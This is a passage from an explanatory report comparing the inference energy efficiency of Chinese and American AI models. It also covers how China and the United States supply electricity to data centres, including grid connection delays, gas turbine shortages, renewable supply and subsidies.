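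If the smaller mixture-of-experts Qwen model, which uses 3.6 times less energy per token, reasons through a question in the same 7,035 tokens, it uses 620 joules, or about 0.09 joules per token. If the dense model answers the same question directly in 627 tokens, it uses 95 joules. The mixture-of-experts model therefore uses 6.5 times as much energy on the question, despite using less per token. It would have to succeed more than 6.5 times as often to use less energy per solved task, though users may be willing to pay for the extra electricity to get a more reliable answer.

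Counting tokens isn't enough to compare models' energy use either. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by token count put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Two of Google's Gemma models wrote almost the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

### What independent tests have found

The ranking of Chinese and American models changes from test to test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tested several in August 2025. The AI Energy Score project published a larger set of measurements that December. Yang and Armour tested 86 models in 2026, some of them released as recently as August. Each row of this table picks two models from one test:

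| Test | Conditions | Lower energy | Higher energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Eight A100 chips, 25-token answers | gpt-oss-120b (US): 1.84 Wh | Qwen3 30B (China): about 8 Wh |
| AI Energy Score | Reasoning, one request at a time | Qwen3-0.6B (China): 0.55 Wh | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (US): 9.5 Wh |
| Yang and Armour | Busy servers, per correct answer in competition maths | gpt-oss-120b (US): 1.5 Wh | GLM-4.7 (China): 50 Wh |

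The Hugging Face result for Qwen comes to more than 1,000 joules per token, thousands of times what the ML.ENERGY measurements imply for a model of this kind on a busy server. Most of that electricity must have gone to idle hardware. The AI Energy Score tests also leave chips underused, because they process requests one at a time. When Yang and Armour processed requests this way on eight H100s, energy per token rose 6.6-fold on average. The project's result for Qwen3-0.6B mainly reflects the model's small size, since Microsoft's Phi model is more than 20 times larger and presumably much more capable.

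Reasoning settings greatly affected energy use in these tests. Fortune (2025) reported that the Phi model used 9,462 Wh for 1,000 prompts with reasoning on and about 18 Wh with it off. The difference was smaller for OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model, which used 5,313 Wh on its low setting and 8,504 Wh on its high one.

Yang and Armour's study is the best of the three for comparing models, because the researchers kept the servers busy and recorded scores as well as energy use. The table shows the two extremes among models that scored at least 80% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 33-fold gap is partly due to hardware, since gpt-oss-120b ran on one workstation GPU and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran on eight H100s. But when Yang and Armour ran the same models on four different machines, energy use varied only about fourfold.

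They also found that IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on used 27 times as much energy as Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning, and scored slightly lower. Both models are American and ran on the same GPU. For each of three memory sizes, they identified a model that, without reasoning, came within five points of the best score while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. Two of these models were Alibaba's and one was Google's.

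Limits on answer length affect the rankings too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of four models on the 2026 AIME when answers were limited to 32,000 tokens, but first when the limit was 128,000. The four models used up to 6.1 times as much energy with the higher limit. Reasoning raised the typical score of Nvidia's Nemotron models by 20.6 points but lowered that of the Qwen models by 0.7, probably because many of the Qwen models' reasoning answers reached the limit.

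The largest Chinese models were beyond the study's budget. The cloud company Neuralwatt has published figures from its own service, in Neuralwatt's *Reviewing K3, DSv4F, and GLM5.2 Models for Real-world Energy Impact*. It compared three Chinese models, including Kimi K3, which the company Moonshot AI released in July 2026:

| | Active parameters | Energy per output token (GLM 5.2 = 1) | Energy for one data-analysis job |
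|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 3.6 | 0.32 kWh |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 billion | 1 | 0.17 kWh |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 0.19 | 0.007 kWh |

Kimi K3 used 19 times as much energy per token as DeepSeek V4 Flash and 46 times as much for the job. This was not a controlled test, since the models ran on different Nvidia chips and DeepSeek's didn't complete every part of the job. Still, the gap is far too wide to treat Chinese models as equally efficient. K3 is also the stronger model, though not by much on the index of Vals AI, a testing company, where it scored 57% and V4 Flash was 4% behind.

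### What American companies disclose

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini text prompt covers more than most of these tests because it includes cooling, idle machines and the parts of the server other than the AI chips. Yang and Armour, citing Google's data, put the total at about 1.7 times the energy of the active chips, so the chips use about 0.14 Wh. Chung and colleagues measured an average of 0.05 Wh for chat answers from open models. The roughly threefold difference doesn't show that Gemini is less efficient, because their average includes small models and Google hasn't published the size of its model or the length of its median answer.

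A median also doesn't show how much energy the heaviest prompts use. If 95% of prompts used 0.24 Wh and the other 5% used 24 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh but the average would be 1.4 Wh. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given an average of 0.34 Wh for a ChatGPT query. Altman did not explain how OpenAI calculated it. A member of the ML.ENERGY team told the University of Michigan (2026) that no direct measurements of AI's power use are available.

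Researchers therefore estimate the energy use of closed models from open ones. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, gives a median of 0.31 Wh per query for models with more than 200 billion parameters. IntuitionLabs reports their estimate for long reasoning answers as 3.91 Wh. According to Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, the 0.31 Wh comes from calculations for DeepSeek-R1 and two American open models. An estimate for ChatGPT that is based partly on a DeepSeek model can't show whether ChatGPT or DeepSeek is more efficient.

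The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* has a similar limitation. It matches each closed model to open models that perform similarly, then assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, so its results leave out any difference in how long the models reason.

Estimates also depend on which equipment they include. Yang and Armour found that Nvidia's GB10, a small desktop system, used 39% less energy than a workstation GPU when they counted only its graphics processor, but 3% more when they counted the whole chip package, including memory.

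### Why prices are a poor guide

DeepSeek's low prices don't show that its models use little energy, because electricity is a small part of the cost of inference. In Yang and Armour's comparison, chips worth $24,000–34,000 used $500–1,700 of electricity a year. Prices also depend on the cost of staff and buildings, and on how much profit a company wants or how large a loss it will accept to win customers.

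Kimi K3 costs 54 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to eesel AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash vs Kimi K3*. Neuralwatt's energy gap was 19-fold, so estimating energy from price would overstate the difference almost threefold. A model with higher prices per token can even cost less to use. Vals AI (2026) found that the September successor to V4 Flash cost less per test on most agentic benchmarks, although its list prices were two to four times higher, because it completed tasks more efficiently.

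Chinese models aren't always cheaper, either. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of office work. K3 took nearly an hour per task but scored higher. This doesn't show which model used more electricity, for the same reasons that DeepSeek's low prices don't.

### How far can a national comparison go?

Open models from the two countries can be compared fairly on the same hardware, at the same level of performance and with the same limits on length. On that basis, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all have very efficient models. Comparing the best closed American models with the best Chinese ones would need measurements that only the companies can make.

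Differences in release date complicate even a fair comparison. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model released six months after another would need about a third of the energy for the same task, whichever country it came from. However, when Yang and Armour ran older and newer models on the same machines, they found no clear trend in energy per benchmark point by release date. Better chips and serving software may therefore account for much of the decline the IEA estimates, though Yang and Armour tested few models from before mid-2025.

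Efficient model designs also spread more easily than chips. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so an American cloud company can run V4 on Nvidia's newest systems and benefit from both the Chinese design and the better hardware. A Chinese company running the same model on Ascend chips benefits only from the design.

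## How does China power its data centres?

Chinese data centres get most of their electricity from the public grid, and about 70% of it comes from coal. China as a whole has plenty of spare electricity because state-owned companies build power plants and lines ahead of demand, but a large site in a crowded area can still wait years for a connection. The government is steering new data centres towards the wind and solar farms of the north and west, where power is cheap. On average, though, heavy industry pays more for electricity in China than in the United States.

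### What 543 GW of new capacity can produce

China generated about 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, 2026). It also added 543 GW of generating capacity that year. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race* (2026) reports that China has added more capacity since 2021 than the United States has in its entire history.

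If the plants added in 2025 ran at full power all year, they would produce about 4,760 TWh, more than all American power plants together. They will actually produce less than a quarter of that, because 80% of the new capacity is solar and wind. pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for those two sources, which leave 109 GW for everything else:

| | Added in 2025 | Full-power hours a year | Expected annual output |
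|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 1,100 | 350 TWh |
| Wind | 119 GW | 2,000 | 240 TWh |
| Coal, gas, nuclear, hydropower and other | 109 GW | 4,100 | 450 TWh |
| Total | 543 GW | | 1,040 TWh |

Full-power hours are a plant's annual output divided by its capacity. The hours for solar and wind are round-number assumptions, but multiplying them by China's average capacity in 2025 gives the roughly 2,300 TWh the two sources generated that year. The last row uses the average for China's existing plants of those kinds. New coal plants may run for fewer hours, since the government wants them partly as backup.

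The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that Chinese electricity demand will rise by an average of 520 TWh a year until 2030. The plants added in 2025 could therefore cover about two years of growth.

In the first ten months of 2026, Chinese power plants ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power on average, a third of the maximum and 214 hours fewer than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). Some of the fall comes from the growing share of solar, which never runs for many hours. But capacity was 10.9% higher than a year earlier, while output from the larger producers rose by only 1.8%, so demand growing more slowly than supply probably contributed too.

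### Why the official target is so far below the forecast

In June 2026, the government published a five-year energy plan with a target of 5,400 GW of capacity by 2030, up from 3,890 GW in 2025, according to OPIS's *China Maps 2030 Clean Energy Targets, Power Market Reforms*. That is an increase of about 1,500 GW. A few months earlier, the research firm BloombergNEF had forecast an increase of more than 3,400 GW in its main scenario.

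Much of the difference arises because China tends to set targets it can easily beat. It reached its previous 2030 goal of 1,200 GW of wind and solar six years early, as Patel and Liu (2026) note in *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ for renewables mean for climate change?* An analyst quoted in Benchmark's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan for New Energy System Development* calls the new targets a floor. The targets require about 190 GW of new wind and solar a year, less than half of what China built in 2025.

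But BloombergNEF's forecast now looks too high. China would have to add an average of 680 GW a year to meet it, a quarter more than the 2025 record. In the first ten months of 2026, it added only about 270 GW, including 130 GW of solar. At that pace the year's total would be about 325 GW, although developers often rush to finish projects in December. Patel and Liu report that investors in rooftop and other small solar projects face lower returns and new limits on selling power to the grid. Unless construction speeds up again, the 2030 total will be much closer to the plan than to the forecast.

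Even under the plan, supply would roughly keep up with demand. Renewable output would rise by 2,000 TWh by 2030, while the IEA expects demand to rise by 2,600 TWh. New nuclear plants and existing coal plants, many of which could run for more hours, could supply the other 600 TWh.

Forecasts differ on how much of the new demand will come from data centres. China's National Energy Administration puts computing centres' electricity use at 170 TWh in 2025 and expects it to reach 800 TWh by 2030, about 6% of the national total, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). BloombergNEF expects a share of 2%, or roughly 270 TWh. Under the official forecast, use would grow by an average of 126 TWh a year, about an eighth of what the plants added in 2025 can produce annually.

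### How China ends up with spare power, and what it costs

Chinese planners set targets for new capacity, and state-owned companies build most of the large power plants and nearly all of the grid. They don't need to wait for a particular customer to sign up. Building ahead of demand is less risky in China than in a country where demand is flat. Chinese consumption has been growing by about 5% a year, so it would absorb a 10% surplus in about two years. In Zhao, Fan and Han's *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, a cover story for the business magazine Caixin, utilities analyst Gao Xing contrasts China's steady investment in its grid with two decades of underinvestment in the United States.

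Long-distance lines let one region use another's surplus. According to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service by July 2026, and its regions could exchange more than 380 GW. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, and the energy a wire loses as heat is proportional to the square of the current. Doubling the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter, so high voltages make it practical to send power from the western deserts to the coast.

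Goldman Sachs analysts estimated in late 2025 that by 2030 China would have spare power capacity of more than three times the world's data-centre demand.

The head of the National Energy Administration expects investment of more than 20 trillion yuan (about $3 trillion) in key energy projects and new kinds of energy business between 2026 and 2030, according to China Policy's *blueprint for new energy system with over C¥20 tn in investment*. Companies that borrow for these projects have to repay the loans whether or not the plants are busy. The drop in running hours in 2026 left the average plant with 8% less electricity to sell per unit of capacity. Some provinces that host data centres have little money to cover losses. TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* (2026) describes Guizhou, in the south-west, as "drowning in debt".

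China also wastes some of its renewable output. When local demand is low and the transmission lines out of a region are full, grid operators order wind and solar farms to produce less, a practice called curtailment. Patel and Liu cite a report by the think tank Global Energy Monitor, which found that curtailment is increasing in the north and north-west, especially for solar. The think tank blames inflexible contracts and operating rules as well as a shortage of lines. In Shandong and Sichuan, wholesale prices have fallen below zero on sunny and windy afternoons.

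### Plenty of power, but not always a connection

David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that connecting a new data centre to the grid is "a non-issue in China". Wang Zesen, who works at a research institute of the grid company for northern Hebei, says that data centres there wait at least three to five years to connect to substations of 220 kilovolts or more.

Both could be right, since Fishman was describing the country in general and Wang a crowded area near Beijing. Data centres use more than 10% of the electricity in Wang's region. Zhao and colleagues report that in Datong, a city further west, computing accounts for 26.2% of the load on the local grid and uses more electricity than the coal industry. Developers can build a large data centre in 8 to 24 months, but a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build. Grid companies also struggle to predict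 how much power a site will use, because some data centres fill up immediately and others stay mostly idle for years.

Data centres can ease the strain by using less power at busy times. During an evening peak in August 2026, 11 computing centres in northern Hebei cut their demand by more than 100 MW within about ten minutes. Such cuts are useful in an emergency, but they don't remove the need for new substations.

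### Moving computing to the west

In 2022, the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to move data centres closer to cheap land and renewable power, and named eight national hubs. According to Eco-Business' *Is China's energy system ready for the AI boom?*, the hubs in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou are supposed to handle work that can wait, such as training models and storing data. Those around Beijing, Shanghai, the southern coast and Chengdu–Chongqing focus on services that need quick responses. Electricity use at the eight hubs has grown by about 40% a year over the past three years.

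The government also wants data centres to use power that would otherwise go to waste. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, points out that the largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, two of the regions with the highest curtailment. The new energy plan calls for connecting computing directly to wind and solar farms and treats it as a source of electricity demand, whereas the previous plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build. Ma sees this partly as a response to foreign complaints about China's solar exports, since panels that power Chinese data centres don't have to be sold abroad.

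Distance limits what the western sites can do, though the delay is often a minor problem. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Ulanqab, a computing centre in Inner Mongolia, is 300 kilometres from Beijing and has a delay of 4.2 milliseconds. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, is roughly 1,700 kilometres from Shanghai, so a round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds. Such a delay could matter for financial trading or controlling a vehicle, but it is much shorter than the time a chatbot takes to write an answer.

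Data centres in Zhongwei already handle training and inference for 13 large models, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). Zhao and colleagues' claim that moving inference for consumers out of the east is "nearly impossible" therefore seems too strong.

Moving large amounts of data is harder. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about three months to send over a line that carries one gigabit per second. An executive at a computing company told Zhao and colleagues that firms sometimes transport the data on hard drives instead. Faster lines can cost more than a company saves on electricity.

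### Direct supply from wind and solar farms

Zhongwei has the best-known data-centre cluster with its own renewable supply. In May 2026, a 500 MW solar farm about a kilometre away began sending power to the cluster over dedicated lines. A 1.5 GW wind farm 40 kilometres to the south was due to follow in September. The whole project costs 8.7 billion yuan ($1.3 billion), according to *中卫绿电直供数据中心，发出电几乎全部变成算力* (2026), a report in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily. The operator says the direct lines lose less than 3% of the power, compared with about 5% through the public grid, where the voltage is raised and lowered several times.

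Together, the two farms should produce 4.3 TWh a year. Xinhua puts the cluster's annual demand, including planned additions, at 2.29 TWh, an average of about 260 MW. The farms would therefore produce nearly twice what the data centres need.

Even so, wind and solar can't guarantee power at every hour. On a still night the data centres will need 260 MW from batteries or the grid, although the operator says wind will take over when the sun sets and provide renewable power around the clock. One China Mobile facility in the cluster already gets over 80% of its electricity from renewables. It reached that share before the wind farm was finished, so it presumably buys some renewable power through the grid as well.

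Investors overreacted to the idea. Shares in Datang International, a power company, rose by more than 130% in a month after the solar farm opened. The company had to warn investors that it had invested only in power generation and had no combined computing and power project in operation.

### Why coal still matters

New data centres in the national hubs must get at least 80% of their electricity from renewables. This rule doesn't cover older sites or those outside the hubs, and most Chinese data centres are in the east, where coal supplies about 70% of the electricity. The IEA estimates that coal also supplies about 70% of the electricity for data centres nationally, according to Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026).

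Power from western China isn't free of coal either. China built huge wind and solar bases in the north to supply the rest of the country, but coal plants produce 42% of the electricity they send out. The coal plants keep the transmission lines full when wind and sunshine are weak.

China keeps so much coal power because it can count on only a small share of its wind and solar capacity at critical times. The government wants that share to be at least 11% for wind and 6% for solar by 2030, with help from batteries. In October 2026, China had 710 GW of wind and 1,330 GW of solar. At those rates, it could rely on only about 160 GW of the total during a shortage. Data centres run day and night, so they need another source of power when wind and solar fall short, and in China that is usually coal.

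Coal's share should fall. The government wants half of all electricity to come from non-fossil sources by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China targets 50-pct non-fossil power generation by 2030* (2026). Carbon Brief reported that the IEA expects renewables and nuclear power to supply 60% of the electricity for Chinese data centres by 2035.

### Subsidies for sites with Chinese chips

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centres. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that technology companies had complained about the cost of running chips from Huawei and Cambricon, most of which use more power than Nvidia's. According to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025), the discounts were for sites that used domestic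 chips instead of foreign ones.

If electricity is half the price, a system that uses twice as much power for the same computing has the same power bill. A Huawei system that needs 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's would still have a bill 15% higher. With a fourfold gap, the bill would be twice as high.

The central government has since pushed harder in the same direction. Around the time of the report, it banned foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. In May 2026, four government bodies issued a plan to give AI a secure, affordable energy supply by 2027. A month later, *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would use mostly Chinese chips. If local governments keep offering the discounts, many more sites could qualify, which would make the subsidies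 more expensive.

### Is Chinese electricity really cheap?

It depends on where the data centre is. Zhao and colleagues report that the Zhongwei project will lower the price there to 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about 20% below the local average. A developer in Zhongwei told People's Daily that electricity for data centres there costs almost 50% less than in the east. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the prices compare as follows:

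| | US cents per kWh |
|---|---|
| Zhongwei, with direct supply | 5.4 |
| Zhongwei, local average | about 6.7 |
| Eastern China, implied by the developer's comparison | about 10 |
| United States, average wholesale price | 4.8 |
| United States, with 1–4 cents for delivery | 5.8–8.8 |

The American wholesale price is for the first half of 2025 and comes from the IEA's *Trends in wholesale markets differ across regions*. Wholesale prices were broadly stable in the second quarter of 2026. The delivery charge is an assumption, because charges vary between contracts and between data-centre states such as Virginia and Texas. An American site pays only slightly more than one in Zhongwei if the charge is low, and about 60% more if it is high, which is still less than a site in eastern China pays.

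Some Chinese power costs are much lower. Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, puts the cost of generating solar power at about two cents per kilowatt-hour. That excludes backup for the night, and Xie notes that sending the power east can easily double the cost. A data centre that paid Zhongwei's direct-supply price and got the largest subsidy would pay 2.7 cents, and the local government would pay the other half of the price.

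Electricity for energy-intensive industries is cheaper on average in the United States than in China, which contradicts the common claim that electricity is cheaper in China as a whole. The IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* found that these industries in the European Union paid more than twice as much for electricity in 2025 as those in the United States, and nearly 50% more than those in China. Chinese prices were therefore about a third higher than American ones. The IEA's figures for 2019 imply a difference of about 25%. These averages cover users such as steelworks and chemical plants across each country, so they don't show what a data centre in Ningxia or Texas pays.

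Price differences of this size matter less for AI than Xie suggests. Xie calls electricity the main cost of AI services, and Xinhua reports that it makes up 60–70% of a data centre's operating costs. But operating costs exclude the chips and the building. A saving of two cents per kilowatt-hour would cut the bill for a 1 GW site running at full power by about $175 million a year, roughly 2% of the $8 billion a year needed to recover the cost of the site.

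## How do American developers get power, and what slows them?

For American developers, getting power quickly matters more than getting it cheaply. A grid connection can take over five years in some regions, and a developer who orders gas turbines to avoid that wait may not receive them for three to seven years. Many developers will therefore pay more to get power sooner. They can build their own gas plant or solar farm, or agree to use less grid power when supplies are tight.

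### From site selection to operation

A developer first looks for land near strong transmission lines, fibre-optic cables and often a gas pipeline, then asks the local utility for a connection. The utility and the regional grid operator simulate the grid with the new site at full power, including what would happen if a line or power plant failed when demand was high. The results show which upgrades the site needs, such as a substation or a new line. The developer signs a contract and pays a deposit, and the utility orders transformers and circuit breakers. The developer also needs local zoning approval and, for onsite generators, an air-quality permit. Construction can go ahead in the meantime, but a finished building may have to wait for power until the last grid upgrade is complete.

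The process for getting power varies by region. PJM runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including Northern Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centres. PJM has a queue for new power plants but none for large users. Instead, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), utilities ask PJM each year to add their customers' projects to its long-term demand forecast. Twelve utilities did so in September 2026.

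The best data on waiting times are therefore for power plants. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, use these data to estimate how long a data centre would wait. The first row of this table gives their regional medians for 2018–2023, so current waits may be longer:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection, from request to operation | 2.5–5 years, depending on the state |
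| PJM's studies for new power plants and large users | about 2 years |
| Delivery of a new gas turbine | 3–7 years |
| Delivery of transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers | often several years |
| Construction of a gas plant | about 3.5 years, partly while waiting for the turbine |
| Permits and construction for solar with batteries | about 2 years |

A data centre with a grid connection also needs enough power plants to supply it. PJM holds auctions that pay plants to be available in a future year. Crosier and colleagues report that the July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources, while PJM's demand forecast for the same year had risen by roughly 2,000 MW. High prices don't automatically fix this, because a power plant takes years to build, the investor can't undo the decision if demand falls short, and each new plant lowers the price the investor's other plants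 receive.

PJM has tried to speed up the most advanced projects. Under a fast track that regulators approved in June 2026, it will consider up to ten power plants a year for two years, as Howland reports in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* (2026). Each plant must have at least 250 MW of capacity and be able to start within three years. Twenty plants of the minimum size would add 5 GW. Grid operators have also reformed their ordinary queues, but the industry group Advanced Energy United had found no evidence by June that requests were moving faster, according to Howland's *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* (2026).

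### Why turbines take so long

Gas-turbine makers have far more orders than they can fill quickly. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, reports that the American manufacturer GE Vernova had 122 GW of gas equipment under contract in October 2026, including deposits that reserve production slots. It shipped 5 GW in the third quarter. At that rate, the equipment under contract would take about six years to ship. The company was already selling slots for delivery in 2032, and it expected its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders.

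Germany's Siemens Energy said in August that the wait for a gas turbine was three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). That is shorter than the five to seven years that Crosier and colleagues give. The wait depends on the model and on whether the buyer has reserved a place, so a developer who paid a deposit in 2024 could receive a turbine years before one who orders now.

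Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market, as Patel reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). Some developers are buying used turbines instead. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate that global orders stood at 110 GW at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60–70 GW.

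AI only partly explains the shortage of gas turbines. About 80% of GE Vernova's gas customers are traditional buyers such as utilities, and the rest are buying for data centres. A fall in AI investment would free some places on the production line, but many other buyers would still be waiting.

Transformers are also scarce, partly because manufacturers can't get enough of the special steel that goes into their cores. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer production capacity by 50%, but only by 2030.

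### Which equipment depends on China?

The leading suppliers of large gas turbines are American, German and Japanese, but solar and battery projects depend much more on Chinese suppliers. China makes most of the world's solar panels and most of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the type assumed in the study by Newkirk and colleagues. The researchers warn that a trade dispute could delay projects that need panels or batteries.

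The IEA reports that trade restrictions have already affected batteries and the critical minerals used in advanced power electronics. The quickest power plants to build are therefore also the most dependent on China. American developers can reduce this risk by buying from other countries, though probably at a higher price.

### Onsite gas

Many developers want to build gas plants on their own sites. Elon Musk's company xAI used portable turbines to start its first data centre in Memphis in 2024, and OpenAI later chose turbines for extra power at its first Stargate site in Texas. Rented and spare machines can arrive much sooner than new ones, but Newkirk and colleagues expect continued construction to use them up.

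Onsite plants need a lot of spare capacity. An isolated site can't draw on hundreds of other plants when one fails, as a public grid can, so it has to keep its own reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. It also has to handle the rapid swings in an AI site's load. The IEA calculates that a developer must build 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, and some of it would usually be idle.

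The IEA estimates that 15–27 GW of onsite gas may supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. All American data centres drew an average of about 26 GW in 2025. But satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects the IEA tracks. The turbine shortage also makes the agency doubt that onsite gas will get large numbers of data centres powered sooner. It says most developers still prefer a grid connection.

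The cost of power depends heavily on the size of the plant. In the model by Newkirk and colleagues, power from a small plant of 10–20 MW costs 25–30 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), while power from the largest and most efficient plants costs closer to grid prices. Fuel is the biggest source of uncertainty. The difference in gas prices between Oklahoma and California alone changes the cost by 8–11 cents per kWh.

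Data centres are helping to shift investment in fossil-fuel power towards the United States. US investment in gas power tripled in 2025, and the IEA expects total American spending on fossil-fuel power plants to overtake China's in 2026, according to *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power* (Gabbatiss, 2026). China's spending should fall because of policy changes and the effect of the Iran war on gas prices. The comparison is in dollars, so part of the American increase reflects higher turbine prices rather than additional capacity.

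Since the start of 2025, developers of American data centres with their own gas plants have approved more investment in new turbines than any country except the United States. The IEA notes that their orders are making turbines harder to get elsewhere.

### Flexible connections and batteries

A flexible, or "non-firm", connection lets a site use the grid most of the time but requires it to cut demand when the grid is under stress. This can shorten the wait because grid operators plan lines and power plants for the busiest hours of the year. If the site can stay off the grid during those hours, it may not need every upgrade before it opens.

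Such cuts could cost very little compared with a long delay. If a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips had to halve its computing for 100 hours a year, it would lose $12 million in annual rental income, at the price of $2.40 per chip-hour that Newkirk and colleagues use. A full year without power would cost it $2.1 billion. Real cuts could be more disruptive, because a winter storm can last for days and some customers can't wait for their answers.

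Batteries or onsite generators can keep the chips running during a cut. The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide could have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. Many operators will need them anyway to smooth the swings in AI workloads. But batteries run out, and those in the study by Newkirk and colleagues last four hours at full power. A site that faces longer cuts will need another source of power or have to stop some of its work.

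SPP, the grid operator for the central US, can now offer a connection of this kind. Federal regulators approved its conditional service for large users in June 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). PJM has proposed an interim service for sites waiting for upgrades. Developers need to know how often operators will demand cuts in power use before choosing how much backup to buy, but these services are too new for anyone to know.

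### Fuel cells and nuclear power

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They come in small units, so a developer can install them in stages and cover a failure with a few spares. In 2025, the manufacturer Bloom Energy said it could power an entire data centre for the cloud company Oracle within 90 days. A supplier's promise about a single site is weak evidence of how quickly the industry could deliver gigawatts. Newkirk and colleagues suggest that fuel cells could also cover the few hours a year when a solar farm and its batteries fall short.

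Nuclear plants run day and night, which suits data centres, but they won't provide much new power soon. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, then expected to restart in 2028. Restarting a reactor avoids building a new one, but few closed American reactors are in good enough condition. Small modular reactors, which companies hope to make in factories, are further away. Newkirk and colleagues cite earlier research that considered the supply chains for these reactors unlikely to mature in time for near-term AI demand.

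### What is it worth to start sooner?

Newkirk and colleagues compared four ways to power an AI training site at 4,317 locations across the continental United States: a grid connection, an onsite gas plant with diesel backup, and two versions of solar with batteries. Their standard site has 100,000 H100 chips and needs a power system that can supply about 131 MW.

The study used local weather to estimate each site's cooling needs and solar output for every hour of the year. It then searched for the cheapest design that could meet the full load in at least 99% of hours, which means a site could be short of power for up to 88 hours a year. The cost covers building the system, running it over its lifetime and replacing the batteries once, at a discount rate of 7%.

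The two solar versions differ in how they distribute power. A conventional system converts the panels' direct current to alternating current and then back for the chips. Using direct current throughout removes the inverters and some of the power losses, which lowers the cost by 18% on average, or 9 cents per kWh. In West Texas, the direct-current system costs 27 cents per kWh and the conventional one 33 cents.

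The cost of off-grid solar power depends mainly on the longest run of cloudy days the system must get through. A site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive about the same sunlight over a year, but solar with batteries costs 21 cents per kWh at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the Californian one.

Without any allowance for speed, the grid is usually the cheapest option. The researchers therefore added the computing that the developer loses while waiting for power:

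**adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + operation + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered**

They value the lost computing at $2.40 for each hour that a chip is idle, the market rent for an H100. The calculation discounts future costs and future electricity in the same way. It assumes that solar takes two years to build, and that the grid takes two and a half to five. For gas, it adds 36 months for turbine delivery to about 12 months of further construction, which makes four years. This table shows how often each option has the lowest adjusted cost:

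| | If gas takes 4 years | If gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 85% of locations | 56% |
| Onsite gas | almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 15% | 9% |

Grid power is most competitive where electricity is cheap and connections are relatively quick, as in East Texas and Georgia. On-site gas generation competes poorly there because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too.

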